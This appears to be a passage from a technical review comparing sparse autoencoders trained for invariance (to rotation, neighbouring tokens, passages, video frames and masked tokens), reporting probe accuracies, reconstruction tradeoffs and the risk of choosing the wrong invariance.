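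The larger gains on questions about orientation are harder to interpret. Reconstructing the rotated activations requires $p$, the number of quarter turns, which an invariant code doesn't contain. The researchers rotated the images, so they could know $p$. If the classifiers received reconstructions turned by the true $p$, some of their accuracy on these questions came from $p$ rather than from the SAE. Someone classifying a new photograph would have to estimate the rotation first.

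An invariant SAE scored highest in every setting except one, which used both rotations and flips, eight active features and 16 features for the classifier. In that setting, ordinary SAEs with four times as many features as the invariant ones scored 0.64 on questions about shape and quadrant, compared with 0.60 for the best invariant SAE.

### Galaxies and blood cells

The real images give a cleaner test, because their labels do not depend on orientation and the probes used the codes directly, without $M$. One dataset has 10,000 galaxy images in four classes, and the other has 41,906 images of single blood cells in 18 classes. Each came with a network already trained on images of that kind. The probes were logistic regressions on the features that varied most between classes.

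Invariant SAEs gave the most accurate probes on both datasets, across three sparsity levels and various numbers of probe features. With enough features, these probes matched a probe on the raw activations for galaxies, but not for blood cells. Erdogan and Lucic acknowledge that raw activations often work better for classification and present probing as a way to compare SAEs with one another.

The invariant SAEs generally reconstructed activations less accurately than the ordinary ones. Of the three invariant methods, the latent loss gave the best reconstructions on galaxies but the least accurate probes. An SAE that does not have to encode orientation loses information about the activations without losing any about the label.

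This is fairly strong evidence that training for invariance can improve an SAE's features for classification. The ordinary SAEs had the same kind of encoder and were also trained on rotated images, yet they still did worse even when made four times as wide. But the paper does not measure how invariant each code became, so it cannot show that accuracy rises with invariance. The ranking of the three losses doesn't show this either, because the latent loss was the worst on galaxies and the best on blood cells.

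### Finding symmetries without training for accuracy

Group crosscoders, another method in Erdogan and Lucic's comparison, represent the rotations inside the dictionary. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) adapts crosscoders, which are SAEs that reconstruct several related activation vectors from one code. Here, the vectors are a network's responses to 32 versions of an image, made from 16 rotations, each with and without a flip. The encoder receives only the unrotated version, and each dictionary element has 32 blocks, one for each version.

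Comparing the blocks of one element shows how the feature responds to rotation. Gorton applied the method to an early layer of InceptionV1, an image network. The blocks for a curve detector matched only after a full turn, so the feature distinguishes a curve from its upside-down copy. The blocks for a line detector matched after half a turn, because a line looks the same upside down. The method also grouped features into families, such as curves and corners, more clearly than an ordinary SAE.

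Gorton did not test classification. Gorton's dictionary also grows with the number of transformations, while Erdogan and Lucic's matrices stay the same size regardless of the number of rotations.

### Neighbouring tokens and passages

Since text has no equivalent of a quarter turn, researchers have trained SAEs on pairs of inputs that should have something in common. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, pair each token with the one before it, on the grounds that the subject of a text changes slowly while grammar changes from word to word. They reserve 20 percent of the features for slowly changing content and add a contrastive loss on those features:

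$$-\log \frac{e^{s(z_t,\,z_{t-1})}}{\sum_j e^{s(z_t,\,z^{(j)}_{t-1})}}$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity between two codes, and $j$ runs over the pairs in the training batch. The loss falls when a token's code resembles that of its neighbour and differs from those of tokens in other texts. The second requirement prevents the features from becoming constant. When the researchers replaced this loss with a penalty on the difference between neighbouring codes, probe accuracy fell by 7 points for predicting a question's subject area and by 10 points for predicting which question a token came from.

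The SAEs trained with the contrastive loss outperformed two ordinary designs on both tasks and lost little or nothing on parts of speech. Reconstruction was almost unchanged. The result for identifying the question is less impressive than it looks because the training explicitly pulls together the codes of tokens from the same text.

It is also debatable whether concepts change smoothly from token to token. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that features for concepts often fire at scattered positions in a text. It trains the SAE on the average activation vector of a whole span.

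In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of averaging activations from the effect of training for shared content. They averaged the activations of Qwen3.5-9B over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. One SAE, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs a passage's average, and another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average of the neighbouring passage. A passage's subject helps to predict the neighbouring average, but its exact wording mostly does not.

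Cross-Chunk was the best of the five SAEs tested at sorting scientific papers into eight fields, both with few labels and on papers from later years, where it reached 82.9 percent accuracy. It was also the best at matching passages from the same document that shared few words. The right passage was among its top five candidates 77.0 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for the temporal SAE, the best of those trained on single tokens.

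Averaging alone explains another of the gains. Mean-Chunk has no objective that favours invariance, but its backtracking feature still fired on 66 percent of texts in which someone abandons a plan, even with words such as "wait" removed. The features from two token-level SAEs fired on fewer than 5 percent.

The original claim is about rewording, which paraphrases match most closely. Huang and colleagues compared several objectives on pairs of paraphrases, measuring the probability that a rare feature stays active after rewording. An ordinary TopK SAE scored 0.585. Training the SAE to activate the same features for both texts raised this to 0.655, while a contrastive loss lowered it to 0.505. The rank stabilization they designed for TopK SAEs did best. The contrastive loss may have failed because two codes can be similar overall when their strongest features match, even if the weaker ones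 near the cutoff differ. They did not test whether any of these changes helped a classifier.

A contrastive loss does not always train for invariance. In *Beyond Matryoshka* (2025), each matching pair is the same code twice, so the loss only pushes the codes of different inputs apart. This reduced the number of dead features but did not train the SAE on which differences to ignore.

### Stability and accuracy in video

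Video allows a more direct check, because researchers can measure how steady a feature is from one frame to the next. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) trained SAEs on DINOv2's activations for short clips of people handling objects. Its contrastive loss pairs the same position in consecutive frames. The paper measured steadiness by the correlation of each feature with itself one frame later, and accuracy with a linear probe for 174 kinds of action. "Nested" SAEs also have a Matryoshka design, in which a fifth of the features must reconstruct the input on their own.

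| Features | Correlation between frames | Variance explained by the SAE | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.435 | – | 17.4 |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.277 | 0.454 | 19.1 |
| Ordinary SAE, smoothed over time afterwards | 0.280 | – | 7.1 |
| Contrastive SAE | 0.299 | 0.320 | 20.2 |
| Contrastive nested SAE | 0.360 | 0.334 | 20.4 |
| Contrastive nested SAE, tuned for steadiness | 0.462 | 0.281 | 20.0 |

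Contrastive training made the features steadier and the probe slightly more accurate, but it worsened reconstruction. Steadier features did not always give higher accuracy. The steadiest SAE was slightly less accurate than the other two contrastive SAEs in the table, and the raw activations were steadier than most of the SAEs but less accurate than all except the smoothed one. The highest accuracy overall, 21.3 percent, came from an SAE with a strong contrastive loss over both time and space.

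The results also depended on the network and the dataset. The contrastive loss made almost no difference on VideoMAE, which had already learned from video, and this fits the pattern in Erdogan and Lucic's results. On another dataset with more camera movement, raw activations reached 33.3 percent, an ordinary SAE 28.3 percent and a contrastive one 30.5 percent. When the camera moves, the same position in two frames may show different things, which makes the training pair wrong.

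A control with random, frozen dictionary elements was nearly as accurate as a learned dictionary (19.6 versus 19.7 percent), although its reconstructions were much worse. This resembles the earlier result with random image patches. Some of the SAEs' advantage over raw activations may therefore come from giving the probe eight times as many inputs.

### Replacing words with dots

*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* trains an SAE without pairs. To reduce feature absorption, it replaces each token of the training text with "..." with probability 0.3, runs the language model on the altered text, and trains the SAE as usual on the resulting activations. Replacing tokens at random changes the activations of the tokens around them and breaks up combinations that usually occur together, so merging a general feature into a specific one does less to lower the SAE's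 training loss.

The SAE gets no information about which two activations should have the same code, and it still has to reconstruct the effects of the dots. The method is therefore more a form of data augmentation than a way to enforce invariance. It usually reduced absorption, by up to 3.8 points on the paper's scale, but results for sparse probing were mixed. The table gives percent accuracy without masking before the arrow and with masking after it.

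| Active features | Pythia 160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 73.5 → 75.6 | 74.5 → 74.2 |
| 40 | 75.1 → 77.1 | 73.3 → 77.3 |
| 80 | 78.7 → 77.7 | 74.7 → 74.2 |
| 160 | 79.6 → 79.6 | 75.7 → 75.4 |

Accuracy rose clearly in three of the eight comparisons. In Chanin's audit, one run per SAE was not enough to reliably detect differences below 3.5 points on the original one-feature version of this benchmark. By that standard, only the gain for Gemma with 40 active features is large enough to detect reliably.

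The paper's gains on the eight shifted datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues come from SAEs with 20 active features, and probes on the raw activations still performed better for both models.

### Choosing the nuisance in advance

Like image networks trained on altered copies, SAEs trained on pairs depend on someone choosing which changes to ignore. This is easy for galaxies, because a galaxy's class does not depend on how it is turned. It is harder for an SAE used to explore a language model, because the tasks are often unknown when training starts.

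Choosing the wrong invariance can remove information that a classifier needs. When Bhalla and colleagues paired each token with a random earlier one instead of its immediate neighbour, accuracy on identifying the question rose by 11 points and accuracy on parts of speech fell by 10. Cross-Chunk discards whatever neighbouring passages do not share, which helps identify the field of a scientific paper but would probably hurt a classifier that has to find one ungrammatical sentence. Some actions in video are defined by their direction, such as pushing something from left to right. A code that stayed exactly the same throughout the clip could not distinguish this from pushing it back.

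Zhao, Kiblawi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Visual Representations via Spatial-Semantic Factorization*, express the conflict between invariance and reconstruction as an inequality. Let $Z$ be the code for an image $X$, and let $t_\theta$ shift the image by a distance $\theta$. If a decoder $D$ can redraw the shifted image from its code, then approximately

$$\left\|\frac{\partial Z}{\partial\theta}\right\| \ge \frac{1}{\sigma_{\max}}\left\|\frac{\partial (t_\theta X)}{\partial\theta}\right\|,$$

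where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the most that the decoder can amplify a small change in the code. If a shift of one pixel changes the image by 1 and the decoder can amplify changes at most tenfold, the code must change by at least 0.1.

To solve this, their network, which is not an SAE, stores what an image contains in a few vectors and where each thing is in a matrix of weights, a separation Ranzato and colleagues also used in 2007. When they shifted the image by 5 to 30 pixels, the vectors barely changed and the weights changed steadily. A classifier can use the vectors alone if it needs only the category, and add the weights if it needs the position. The network still reached 79.1 percent accuracy with a linear probe on ImageNet.
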